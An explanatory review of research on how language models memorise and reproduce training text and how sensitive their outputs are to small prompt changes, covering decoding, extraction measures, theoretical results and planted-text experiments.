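# Sensitivity of language model outputs to small input changes and memorised training data

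## How language models produce text, and what memorisation and sensitivity mean

Large language models are computer programs that generate text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. They are the main component of chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers train a model using an automatic process that adjusts billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the model predicts a very large collection of text well. The trained model can reproduce passages of that text, sometimes at length, which matters for copyright and for the privacy of people whose details appear in it. Its output can also change when the input, or prompt, changes in ways a human reader would barely notice, such as a typo or an extra space. This matters to anyone who relies on the model's answers or on test scores computed from them.

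### Tokens and decoding

Software first splits the text into tokens, which are usually words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. For any sequence of tokens, the model computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. These probabilities are called the next-token distribution. In an example from *The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024), a model whose training data include fairy tales will probably rank "time" highest after "once upon a". To write a longer text, the program picks one token, appends it to the sequence, and runs the model again.

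A decoding rule, which is separate from the model, picks each token. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) explains that the weights fix the probabilities once training ends, while the decoding rule determines which of the possible texts appears. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable next token. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so "Harry" might be followed by "Potter" on most runs and "Truman" on a few. Two common settings adjust sampling. Temperature divides the model's raw scores before they become probabilities. A low temperature favours the most probable tokens, and near zero the result is the same as greedy decoding. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities to sum to one.

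In principle, greedy decoding always gives the same output for the same prompt, but in practice the output can vary a little. Lemley and Cooper list numerical precision, caching and other runtime differences among the causes, along with the way some commercial systems route prompts through different parts of a model. An output that changed after a typo might therefore have changed anyway, so researchers testing sensitivity need to run the unaltered prompt more than once to measure this variation.

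### The probability of a whole passage

The standard test for memorised text splits a training passage in two. The prefix is the opening, which the tester gives to the model as a prompt, and the suffix is the continuation that the model should produce if it has memorised the passage. The generation probability of a suffix with tokens s₁ to sₙ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed with everything before it in place:

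P(suffix | prefix) = P(s₁ | prefix) × P(s₂ | prefix, s₁) × … × P(sₙ | prefix, s₁ … sₙ₋₁)

Each token's probability is at most one, so multiplying the probabilities across a long suffix normally gives a tiny number. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 50-token suffix. If each token has probability 0.9, the whole suffix has probability 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, but if each has probability 0.99, the result is about 60%. A difference that is hard to notice at any single token therefore changes how often the text appears from about once in 194 attempts to about three times in five. Ordinary prose has many points where several words could plausibly follow, so its tokens rarely maintain even a probability of 0.9 for 50 tokens.

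One unlikely token can also greatly reduce the product of the token probabilities. If all 50 tokens have probability 0.99, the product is about 60%. If one of them instead has probability 0.01, the product falls to about 0.6%, nearly as low as if all 50 had probability 0.9.

Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, show how one such token can change the rest of the output. They gave Pythia 12B, a research model, the first 50 tokens of a training passage. Greedy decoding reproduced the next 36 tokens correctly. At the following position the correct token ranked second, so greedy decoding chose the top-ranked token instead, and the rest of its output drifted away from the source. Every later token would have been right if it had chosen the second-ranked token at that one position. Under top-k sampling, the model had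 a 16.2% probability of producing the full suffix, or about one attempt in six.

A suffix with probability p appears at least once in n independent attempts with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 0.5%, a user would need about 600 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing the suffix. A researcher can calculate p without repeated sampling by running the model once over the complete passage and multiplying the probabilities it assigns to the suffix's tokens. This requires access to the token probabilities, so much of the precise work uses open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

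### Memorisation, extraction and regurgitation

A model has memorised a training passage when it stores information about that specific passage, which shows up as an unusually high probability for the passage. Lemley and Cooper compare the distribution to a weighted die that lands on three 95% of the time. In their example, Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, is given only "Mr. and Mrs. Durs" and continues under greedy decoding with the text of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. The term "memorisation" does not imply human-like recall, and researchers generally cannot identify the weights that hold a given passage.

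Extraction means getting a model to output a memorised passage by prompting it. Cooper and Grimmelmann reserve the word for cases where the user intends this, and use "regurgitation" for any output that copies training text, whether or not the user wanted it. On their account, memorisation happens during training, while extraction and regurgitation happen when the model is used. This distinction matters in court disputes over whether a model itself contains a copy. Not all researchers use the terms this way. Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024) note in *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* that some earlier work applied "regurgitation" to deliberately extracted text, and they call accidental copying "non-adversarial reproduction".

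How common accidental reproduction appears to be depends heavily on how long a match must be to count. Aerni and colleagues gave chatbots everyday writing tasks and found that, on average, 8–15% of the resulting text lay in strings of at least 50 characters that also appear verbatim online, excluding anything the chatbot could have copied from the prompt. Fifty characters is only roughly a dozen tokens, and some of these matches are stock phrases. People also reuse stock phrases, but less often. The median human-written text on comparable tasks had no matches of this length.

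Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, used a stricter threshold of 50 matching tokens and searched the full training data of three open models. The models produced a match that long in under 1% of outputs when prompted with everyday sentences, compared with 9–14% when prompted with the openings of training documents. With no prompt, the rate ranged from 1.9% to 41.4% depending on the model and corpus, and most of the long matches were licences, code and templates that occur many times in the training data. A test that uses only the openings of training documents can therefore miss much of what a model reproduces without them.

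A model can reproduce a training passage without having memorised it, for example when the prompt contains the passage and asks the model to repeat it. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles* with 3,000 training passages and 3,000 passages from outside the training data, and the model repeated both at equal rates. The same problem arises in a less contrived test, a published method that searches for a short prompt that makes a model output a chosen sentence. The method counts success as evidence of memorisation if the prompt is shorter than the sentence. It works on a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, but Cooper and colleagues got it to work equally well on a remark that a basketball player made long after the model's training ended.

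Predictable text raises a similar difficulty because a capable model can complete a formula or a cliché without having stored the passage. Testers can correct for this with a matched control, which is text of the same kind that the model cannot have seen in training. Calibrated tests use the control to set the probability a passage must exceed to count as memorised. Failure to extract a passage is weak evidence that the model has not memorised it, since the tester may have used the wrong prompt, or the passage may be stored too weakly to appear in any realistic number of attempts.

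### Kinds of perturbation

A perturbation is a small, deliberate change to a model's input, made to see how it affects the output. The main kinds are easiest to compare when applied to the same prompt, "Please summarize the following text".

| Perturbation | What the experimenter does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Typo | Drops, adds or swaps characters | "Please summarize the follwing text" |
| Spacing | Adds spaces, splits words or joins them | "Please summarize the fol lowing text" |
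| Synonym | Replaces a word with one of similar meaning | "Please outline the following text" |
| Random token | Replaces a token with an arbitrary one | "Please summarize jazz following text" |
| Searched-for token | Uses an algorithm to find a token with a particular effect on the output | Often a string with no meaning to a reader |
| Added context | Puts other text around the intact prompt | A retrieved document, then the prompt |
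| Shifted starting point | Begins the excerpt a few characters earlier or later | "se summarize the following text" |

Researchers have long studied most of these changes. *PromptRobust*, a 2023 study of adversarial prompts, covered typos, synonyms, irrelevant sentences and prompts translated into English from other languages. Experimenters make changes such as adding a typo to see whether the output changes, but when they search for tokens, they have usually decided in advance what the output should become. According to *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024), token-level changes can carry over from one model to another even when they look meaningless to people.

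Researchers shift the starting point of an excerpt when they study memorisation. Cooper and colleagues take a 100-token excerpt from a book, move ten characters forward, take another, and continue to the end. They don't know how the developers divided the books for training, and an excerpt that begins in one place may reveal a memorised passage that the next excerpt does not.

Typos, spacing changes and synonyms usually count as meaning-preserving perturbations, which are changes that leave the correct answer the same. A model's prompt sensitivity is how much its output or score changes under them. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) checked whether such changes preserved the meaning of 2,400 altered test questions, using an AI judge whose verdicts largely agreed with those of human annotators. Only five questions had lost information needed for the answer, for instance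 because a change had broken up the phrase "greater than".

Studies differ in what they count as a small input change. The default typo setting in *Brittlebench* gives each word a 50% chance of being altered, whereas *Are All Prompt Components Value-Neutral?* (2025) inserts stray characters at 10% of token positions, so their results are not directly comparable. Romanou and colleagues point out that a model may tokenise two versions of a question completely differently even though a person would treat them as the same. One wrong letter can split a familiar token into several fragments, so a typo often changes the token sequence more than swapping one common word for another.

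### Measuring a change in output

The simplest measure is exact match, which checks whether the output equals the reference text. It is easy to interpret but ignores near misses. Edit distance counts how many tokens differ. Hamming distance counts the positions at which two sequences differ, while Levenshtein distance is the smallest number of substitutions, insertions and deletions that turns one into the other. The choice between them matters when a model inserts a word. One extra token at the start of a 50-token output shifts every later token, which can give a Hamming distance close to 50 but a Levenshtein distance of two.

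Researchers call an output near-verbatim if it is within a small, stated number of edits of the source. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, show how this differs from exact copying with a passage from *The Great Gatsby*. An early Llama model produced the exact suffix with probability 14.3% and two close variants with probabilities of 14.8% and 6.7%. Adding these gives a chance of at least 35.8% for a near-verbatim copy. Computing the full figure is impractical because, with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, more than a trillion sequences are within two substitutions of a 50-token suffix.

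Change in log-probability is the most sensitive measure. It is the difference between the logarithm of the suffix's probability before and after the perturbation, and it can detect effects that do not change the output text. If a perturbation lowers the probability of the most likely token from 0.9 to 0.6, for example, greedy decoding still picks that token and exact match shows no change. A large change in the text also does not prove that the underlying probabilities changed much. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, a much weaker perturbation is enough to reverse their order, and everything after that point may differ.

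For questions with right answers, the usual measure is the change in accuracy. Accuracy can stay the same even when individual answers change. For example, a model that answers 70 out of 100 questions correctly before and after a rewording may have lost ten correct answers and gained ten others. Romanou and colleagues therefore separate the variation between easy and hard questions from the variation within one question across its altered versions. They ran each version once, so the variation within a question also includes run-to-run variation, and they treat it as an upper limit on the effect of wording.

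### Three questions about memorisation and sensitivity

Do models memorise passages of their training text, or do they only predict text of that kind well? Do small changes to a prompt alter the output, and can anyone predict the direction of the change? Is memorised text more or less sensitive to such changes than other text?

There are reasonable arguments on both sides of the third question. A memorised continuation has a high probability, so it takes a strong disturbance to make another continuation more probable. But the model may assign that high probability only after one exact sequence of words, in which case changing a single token could stop it from reproducing the passage.

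Some evidence already favours a mixed answer. In *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?*, Satvaty, Sharafi and colleagues (2026) tested three open-weight models on 50,000 passages of web text. They measured the log-probability of each passage's suffix, first given the prefix alone and then with a related or an unrelated document before the prefix. They counted a suffix as extractable if its log-probability was above a fixed cut-off, equivalent to an average probability of about 0.61 per token. Many suffixes stayed above the cut-off in every condition. Others crossed it when a document was added, more often downwards than upwards, and nearly all of those had started close to it.

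That last pattern is partly arithmetic, because a modest shift can only move a passage across the threshold for extractability if it was already close. The effect of prefix length is more informative. As the prefix grew from 32 to 128 tokens, the sets of extractable passages with and without the added document became steadily more alike. The added document had less influence when more of the original passage separated it from the suffix. The prefix itself stayed intact in all of these comparisons, so they don't show what happens when the change falls inside the memorised passage.

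## What theory predicts about memorisation and small input changes

Theoretical work has mostly treated memorisation and sensitivity to small input changes as separate subjects. The main argument about memorisation starts from the statistics of rare training examples. On sensitivity, some researchers explain why small changes can alter a model's output, while others argue that the networks behind language models are biased towards functions that such changes rarely affect. The two groups of sensitivity researchers measure different things, so their results conflict less than they seem to.

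### Why accurate learning can require memorisation

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, considers an algorithm that learns to label examples, such as photographs of birds. The examples fall into many groups (one species seen in flight, for instance). A few groups are common and many are rare, so a training set of n examples will contain exactly one example from many of the groups. Memorising the label of such an example improves accuracy if its group has a frequency of around 1/n, because the group will turn up again often enough, but barely improves accuracy if the group is much rarer. The algorithm can't distinguish these cases from a single example, so it has to memorise both kinds of label to be sure of getting the useful ones.

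On Feldman's definition, the degree to which an algorithm has memorised the label of example i is a difference between two probabilities:

mem(i) = P(correct on i, after training with i) − P(correct on i, after training without i)

Feldman proves that an algorithm's error exceeds the best possible error by at least a fixed amount for each example that is the only one from its group and that the algorithm fails to fit. In a worked case with 50,000 groups and n = 50,000 examples, where the i-th most common group has a frequency proportional to 1/i, this amount is about 0.47/n. About 17% of the examples are the only one from their group. An algorithm that does not fit them has an error about 7 percentage points above the best possible error, which is about 15% with ten equally common labels.

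The proof needs several assumptions. If few groups have frequencies near 1/n, not memorising adds almost no error. The algorithm must have no advance information about which groups are rare, and it must be unable to infer an example's label from the rest of the data. Learning one example must also improve predictions for the rest of its group. Feldman shows that this condition holds for some simple classifiers and argues that it probably holds for deep networks.

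*When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (Brown, Bun and colleagues, 2020) extends the argument from labels to whole examples. In one of its tasks, each group fixes some positions in a string of bits and fills the others at random. An algorithm that has seen only one string from a group can't tell which bits are fixed, so it has to keep the random bits too. In a second task, a simplified version of predicting the next symbol in a text, any algorithm with near-optimal accuracy must store a large subset of its training examples almost completely. The proofs assume that the groups are independent, which Brown and colleagues acknowledge is a significant simplification for natural language. The proofs also cover only what information a model contains, not whether anyone could extract it efficiently.

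*An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) was the first attempt to test Feldman's theory on language tasks. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorising rare examples also helps a model handle new combinations of them. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) counts work on language as support for the theory, but cautions that the theoretical settings may not generalise to typical datasets.

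Feldman's definition also leaves out much of what extraction tests find. If a software licence appears a thousand times in the training data, removing one copy changes almost nothing, so each copy's score is close to zero even if the model can recite the licence. Yet repeated text like this made up most of the long matches that Barmina and colleagues found in unprompted output. The long-tail argument gives a reason for models to store rare material, but it doesn't explain why they recite licences.

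### The gap between competing tokens

Whether a small input change affects the output depends heavily on how close the top tokens' logits were before the change. Logits are the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities. If only two tokens are plausible and the first token's logit is higher by g, its probability at a temperature of one is 1/(1 + e⁻ᵍ).

With a gap of 0.1, the leading token has a 52.5% probability. If a rewording reduces the gap by 0.2, that probability falls to 47.5% and greedy decoding switches to the other token. With a gap of 5, the same reduction lowers the probability from 99.3% to 99.2% and the greedy choice stays the same. The log-probability of the originally leading token changes almost 70 times as much when the initial gap is 0.1 as when it is 5.

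Sampling divides the gap by the temperature, so a gap of 5 at temperature 2 has the same effect as a gap of 2.5 at temperature 1. In *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, Farid (2026) used this relationship to study how GPT-2 and Pythia, two older open-weight model families, stop repeating a phrase. The chance of stopping depended exponentially on the gap divided by the temperature. The gap widened as the repetition continued, then levelled off.

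### A bound on the change in log-probability

The two-token example takes the size of the shift as given. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, try to explain where the shift comes from. A language model processes a prompt through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers for every token position, called a hidden state. The hidden state at the last position determines the next-token distribution. Let h₀ and h₁ be the hidden states at that position, at some chosen layer, for two prompts with the same meaning. For a small difference between them, the change in the log-probability of a token y is approximately

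log P(y | h₁) − log P(y | h₀) ≈ ∇log P(y | h₀) · (h₁ − h₀)

The gradient, ∇log P, describes how quickly the log-probability changes as each number in the hidden state changes. The dot product of two vectors equals the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. A cosine is never larger than one, so

|change in log P(y)| ≤ length of the gradient × distance between h₀ and h₁

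This is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and it is only approximate here because the first step drops the higher-order terms.

Liu and Chu applied 12 prompt templates to 500 examples from each of five datasets, using 11 models of up to 4 billion parameters. In Llama 3.2 3B, on a set of science questions, the distance between equivalent prompts rose from near zero in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The gradient shrank over the same layers, but the product of distance and gradient still rose. In an image classifier tested for comparison, images of the same class moved closer together through most of the layers. Liu and Chu conclude that language models are sensitive to wording because, unlike the classifier, they move equivalent inputs apart.

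The comparison is weaker than it looks. The image distances are between vectors of length one, which can never be more than 2 apart, so a distance of 70 must be on another scale. Each layer of a language model adds its output to the existing hidden state, and if the states grow longer with depth, the distance between two states can rise even when the angle between them does not.

A large upper bound also does not mean that the change is large. If the difference between the hidden states is at right angles to the gradient, the first-order change is zero however far apart the states are. In a space of 3,000 dimensions, a randomly chosen direction typically has a cosine of about 0.02 with the gradient, which would make the actual change about 2% of the bound. When Liu and Chu tracked the probability of a digit instead of an answer letter, the bound was higher but the actual change was much smaller.

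They have more direct evidence from a steering test. They ran a model on one prompt, replaced its hidden state at a chosen layer with the one from an equivalent prompt, and then ran the remaining layers. In Qwen1.5 4B, the average difference in log-probability between the two prompts was 2.49 without steering, or a factor of about 12 in probability. Steering a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through the layers reduced it to 1.66, 1.06 and 0.73. The difference in wording therefore affects the output partly through this hidden state. But copying one prompt's state into the other should bring the outputs closer together under almost any explanation of sensitivity, so the test is weak evidence that dispersal is the underlying cause.

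Liu and Chu also found that typos usually moved the hidden state furthest, followed by changes to spacing, capitals and punctuation, and then by replaced words. This is consistent with typos breaking familiar tokens into fragments. In nine of the 11 models, the template explained more of the variation in the next token's logit than the question did. This result is hard to interpret because a template that raises every answer's logit by the same amount doesn't change the answer.

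### Interactions between words

A stable answer can conceal a good deal of change inside the calculation. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, break the score of the correct answer into contributions from sets of words. The score is the logarithm of p/(1 − p), which equals the logit gap when there are only two candidates. They measure it repeatedly with different words masked. For a pair such as "green hand", an idiom for a beginner, the interaction is

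score with both words − score with "green" only − score with "hand" only + score with neither

Larger sets follow the same pattern of alternating signs. In one example, the experimenters changed "Answers" to "ANSWERS" in the template for a question asking which animal does not lay eggs. The interaction between "lay" and "eggs" barely changed, from 0.62 to 0.61, but the interaction among "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06, and the model switched from the right answer to a wrong one. In case studies where the answer stayed the same, 60–80% of the important interactions still reversed sign or changed substantially in size.

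Across 50 open-weight models, Qin and colleagues found less instability in larger models, in models with supervised fine-tuning, and when prompts included worked examples. Models that use all their parameters for every token were generally more stable than those that route tokens to different parts of the network. All four factors mainly stabilised interactions among a few words.

The interactions add up to the model's score as a matter of algebra, as they would for any scoring function, so this is not evidence that the model computes its answer this way. Arithmetic may also partly explain why large sets of words are the least stable, because a four-word interaction combines 16 separate scores, and small independent changes in those scores can add up.

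### How one changed token redirects later text

All of these analyses concern a single next token. In longer output, each chosen token becomes part of the input for the next step, so a small difference can have lasting effects. In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) studied this by treating generation as a dynamical system, in which the state at each step determines the next. They used greedy decoding with a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model. They added tiny random numbers to the prompt's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent its tokens, rather than changing its words. These random numbers were about as small as the rounding steps of the 16-bit arithmetic involved.

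In about 90% of cases, the altered and unaltered runs first produced identical text. During this period, the perturbation changed the hidden states but not the text, and the distance between the two runs' hidden states sometimes even shrank. Eventually the perturbation changed the choice between two tokens. From then on the runs had different text in their contexts, and they separated quickly. The remaining 10% followed less regular patterns.

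Jaca and colleagues also limited how far back the model could attend. If each token could attend only to itself, the perturbation could not spread. With very short windows, the runs diverged almost at once. With intermediate windows, they often never diverged, because identical new text replaced the perturbed prompt in the window. Longer windows still included the prompt, and the runs again diverged, but after a delay.

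Within a single pass through the layers, the perturbation grew in proportion to its initial size, as a first-order approximation assumes. But these perturbations were much smaller than the distance between two differently worded prompts, so the result does not justify Liu and Chu's approximation at the distances they measured. A changed word may also have a much shorter latent period, or none.

### Why a Lyapunov exponent is hard to define for text

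The standard measure of this kind of sensitivity is the Lyapunov exponent. If two nearby states start a distance δ₀ apart and are about δ₀e^(λt) apart after time t, the exponent is λ. A positive value means small differences grow exponentially, which is a defining feature of chaos.

The definition requires starting points that can be arbitrarily close together, which is impossible for texts because two different texts differ by at least one token. Perturbing the embeddings allows small starting distances, but under greedy decoding the difference between the output texts stays at zero until a token changes, then jumps. Jaca and colleagues found that an exponential curve usually fitted this pattern poorly, and they proposed the number of tokens before the first difference as a more robust measure.

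Farid points out that Lyapunov exponents normally describe behaviour over unlimited time in a space of fixed size. A text generator's state is its whole context, which gets longer at every step and never repeats, so researchers can calculate only finite-time versions of these exponents.

Jones (2026), in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, avoids the problem by removing the discrete choice of token. At each step the model receives the average of all token embeddings, weighted by the tokens' probabilities, instead of a single token. The prompt stays fixed and the new average replaces the previous one, so the state always has the same size and the exponents are well defined. Some settings of temperature and steering produced chaos, and others produced a repeating loop. Jones also ran the smallest model twice, changing only how the computer grouped requests into batches.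 The text changed in 173 of 192 chaotic runs but in only 7 of 192 repeating ones.

The mathematics generalises the two-token example. One factor in the growth of a disturbance is large when the leading tokens are nearly tied and shrinks to zero as one token comes to dominate. The exponents do not apply directly to ordinary generation, because there the context grows and the model picks one definite token at each step.

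### The case for low sensitivity

The opposing theory concerns transformers, the type of network used in nearly all current language models. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, consider functions that take a string of n bits and return one of two answers. A function's sensitivity at a given string is the number of single-bit flips that would change its answer, and its average sensitivity is the mean over all 2ⁿ strings.

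| Function | What it reports | Average sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| PARITY | Whether the number of ones is even | n |
| MAJORITY | Whether more than half the bits are ones | Proportional to √n |
| FIRST | The value of the first bit | 1 |

Hahn and Rofin prove that if a transformer computes a highly sensitive function such as PARITY, tiny random changes to its weights will substantially change its answers on long inputs. Such solutions are isolated in the space of possible weights, which helps explain why training has trouble finding them. In one experiment, they trained transformers on some of the 1,024 possible ten-bit strings, labelled by a random function. Across all 1,024 strings, the function the transformers learned was less sensitive than the true one.

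*Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (2022) found that even before training, transformers with random weights mostly compute functions of low sensitivity, more so than LSTMs, an older type of language network. Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, prove that randomly initialised transformers almost surely have some inputs on which bit flips have little effect. For long enough inputs, this rules out even FIRST, which transformers learn well in practice, as Hahn and Rofin note. Results about unlimited input length can therefore be a poor guide to the lengths people use.

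In *Transformers Learn Low Sensitivity Functions*, Vasudeva, Fu and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to language. They added random noise to one token's embedding at a time and recorded how often the model's yes-or-no prediction flipped. In paraphrase recognition, the prediction flipped 0.2% of the time for a transformer and 15% of the time for an LSTM. In duplicate-question matching, the rates were 3% for the transformer and 9% for the LSTM. The noise had a variance of 15, compared with roughly one for the normalised embeddings, so it was closer to erasing a token than to adding a typo.

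These findings are compatible with frequent changes in generated text, because a low rate of change per decision can add up over many decisions. If a small input change had a 0.2% chance of altering each token, independently, the chance of at least one difference in 500 tokens would be about 63%, and everything after the first difference could diverge. Hahn and Rofin's proofs also cover single outputs from encoders, which read the whole input at once, and do not show whether the same limits apply to the decoders that generate text.

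Low sensitivity can also be a problem, since some small input changes should alter the answer. *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) describes transformers trained on inputs containing random errors. They learned a function less sensitive than the correct one, even when the correct one was learnable in principle.

### What this implies for memorised passages

The high probability that protects a memorised passage corresponds to a large logit gap, about 4.6 for a probability of 0.99 in the two-token model. If a prompt change reduced this gap by 1 at all 50 positions of a suffix, greedy decoding would still reproduce every token, but the probability of sampling the whole suffix would fall from about 60% to 26%.

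The protection should also grow as the model recites more of the passage. Each correct token adds more of the original text to the context and increases the distance from the altered part, much as identical text eventually displaced the perturbed prompt in Jaca and colleagues' experiment. The first few tokens after the change should therefore be the most likely to differ from the original.

None of these theories predicts how far a changed prefix will reduce the gap. The proofs by Feldman and by Brown and colleagues concern what a model must store, not which prompts retrieve it. Low average sensitivity doesn't answer the question either, because a function can have low average sensitivity and still depend entirely on one position. FIRST, for example, ignores every bit but one, and flipping that bit always changes the answer. Recall of a passage could depend on a single distinctive word in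 the same way.

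## Experiments that plant text in the training data

A researcher who finds that a published model can recite a passage usually can't tell why. The passage may have appeared many times in the training data, or it may be easy to predict. Planting text removes this ambiguity. The experimenters choose the passages, decide at random how many copies of each go into the training data, and train the model themselves. Passages that get no copies serve as a matched control. Because the assignment is random, a consistent difference between passages with 64 copies and those with none must come from the training.

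### Planted secrets and exposure

The method dates from work on much smaller networks. In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) planted random secrets, which they called canaries, in training data. In one test they added the sentence "My social security number is 078-05-1120" to 5 MB of financial news and trained a network with about 600,000 parameters on the result. When given the sentence up to "078-", the network completed the number under greedy decoding.

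To detect weaker memorisation, they compared the planted secret with every other secret of the same format. If there are R possible secrets and the model gives the planted one the r-th highest probability, then

exposure = log₂ R − log₂ r

A number that ranks first among a billion candidates has the maximum exposure, about 30. A number that was not in the training data typically ranks near the middle, which gives an exposure of 1. Each extra point halves the number of guesses an attacker needs when working down the model's ranking.

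In a second test, the planted number 281265017 ranked first, with about 15 times the probability of the runner-up, 281265117. The other leading candidates were also small edits of the planted number, so memorising it had raised the probability of its neighbours. Greedy decoding from "The random number is" would still have missed the secret, because it would have begun with 0 instead of 2. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026), which applies the method to fine-tuning (further training that adapts an existing model), therefore measures exposure and actual recovery separately.

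The number of copies needed for a model to memorise a canary varied widely. A translation model trained on 100,000 sentence pairs fully memorised a canary after four insertions. In Google's Smart Compose, an email-completion system trained on billions of word sequences, a canary inserted 10,000 times reached an exposure of only 10, which placed it in the top thousandth of candidates but was well below the level needed to extract it. These systems differed in many ways besides the amount of training text.

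### Repetition, dilution and timing

*Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) isolated the effect of corpus size. The researchers trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens of web text. For each model, they trained a second one on the same text plus planted book passages, biographies, chats and test questions. They randomly assigned most items to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. The planted copies made up 0.08% of the smaller corpus and 0.016% of the larger one.

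On nearly every task, the 8-billion-parameter model memorised less from the same number of copies when it trained on the larger corpus. The larger model also memorised more than the smaller one. Wei and colleagues ran a simple membership test, which used the model's probability for a passage to guess whether it was in the training data. For the largest model and passages from little-known books, the test ranked a planted passage above an unplanted one 54% of the time after one copy, where guessing would give 50%. This rose to 56% after four copies, 73% after 16 and 99.6% after 64.

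Extracting a text took more copies in the training data than detecting that the model had memorised it. For Wikipedia passages in the 8-billion-parameter model trained on the smaller corpus, memorisation was detectable from log-probability at four copies, but from exact reproduction only at 16. Extraction also depended on the prompt. After 16 copies of a biography, the same model filled in personal details almost perfectly when given all the preceding text, but much less accurately when given only the person's name.

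Memorisation depended strongly on when the text appeared in training. When Wei and colleagues planted text only in the first quarter of training, the finished 1-billion-parameter model showed no memorisation of it. Planting the same text only in the last quarter produced more memorisation than spreading it throughout training.

### Where the prompt has to start

Xu, Solergibert i Llaquet and colleagues (2025), in *Positional Fragility in LLMs*, tested much longer recitations. They trained models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on 83 billion tokens, 2% from public-domain books and the rest from educational web pages. Each book excerpt had 8,192 tokens, which filled the models' context window, the most text they can process at once. They put groups of 500 excerpts into the training data between 1 and 128 times. They then gave each model the first 50 tokens of an excerpt and had it continue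 the text using greedy decoding.

The table shows the longest suffix that each model reproduced without error and, in brackets, the number of excerpts for which it did so.

| Copies in training | 1B model | 3B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | None | None | 50 tokens (2) |
| 16 | 50 tokens (1) | 500 tokens (4) | 5,000 tokens (2) |
| 32 | 3,000 tokens (1) | 7,000 tokens (1) | 8,000 tokens (46) |
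| 64 | 5,000 tokens (1) | 7,000 tokens (3) | 8,000 tokens (131) |
| 128 | 7,000 tokens (1) | 8,000 tokens (3) | 8,000 tokens (248) |

No model reproduced even 50 tokens exactly when the training data contained fewer than eight copies of an excerpt. With 128 copies, the largest model reproduced 8,000 tokens for about half of the excerpts.

Recall fell sharply when the prefix started slightly later in the excerpt. Xu and colleagues scored each 500-token output by the longest sequence of tokens it shared, in order, with the true text, as a fraction of that text's length. Unrelated passages score about 0.18. After training on 128 copies, the smallest model scored 0.74 and the largest 0.97 when given a 500-token prefix from the very start of the excerpt. When the prefix started 64 or 128 tokens later, all three models needed longer prefixes to recall much of the text, and none did as well as it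 had from the start. At these offsets the 8-billion-parameter model did no better than the 3-billion-parameter one.

Xu and colleagues attribute this to models using the earliest tokens in the context window as "retrieval anchors", cues on which recall of the whole passage depends. They relate it to an earlier finding that transformers give a disproportionate share of their attention to the first few tokens. To test whether the anchor was the special marker that opens every document, they retrained the smallest model without access to it. Recall from the start of the excerpt barely changed, which suggests that the opening words can serve as the anchor without the marker. Recall from a 50-token offset improved a little, by up to about 40 tokens in 500.

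In the smaller models, short prefixes from the start of an excerpt also triggered more recall than long ones. This is weaker evidence for anchors, because the suffix always begins where the prefix ends, so a longer prefix tests recall of a later part of the excerpt, which the model may have stored less well.

In a further experiment, they replaced the first 4,000 tokens of each excerpt with unrelated book text before training. Prompts from the rest of the excerpt then produced text no closer to the source than unrelated text, even after 128 copies. But the largest model's average probability per token (a geometric mean) rose from 1% after one copy to about 28% after 128. Without the replacement, it was 99%. Moving the passage deeper into the window prevented extraction, but the model had still memorised much of it.

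### Repeated random strings

Book text is partly predictable, so some correct tokens in these experiments may be good guesses. Speicher, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Memorisation in LLMs*, avoided this by repeatedly training models of up to 13 billion parameters on random strings of letters. Most models first learned which letters occurred, and their accuracy plateaued at the level expected from guessing randomly among them. Pythia 1B reached this point after about eight repetitions of a 1,024-token string. The models' accuracy then rose towards 100% as they memorised the letters at individual positions, in no particular order.

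Strings drawn from 26 letters took fewer repetitions to memorise than strings drawn from two, which Pythia 1B had not fully memorised after 100 repetitions. Strings also took more repetitions when Speicher and colleagues kept 26 letters but made "a" far more common, so the cause was the predictability of the string and not the size of its alphabet. In *Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models*, Duan, Khona and colleagues (2025) found the opposite in natural text, where models reproduced simple, compressible passages more easily. However, the measures differ, because a model can reproduce a natural passage by combining memory with guessing. Predictable strings also scored higher during the guessing phase of the random-string experiments.

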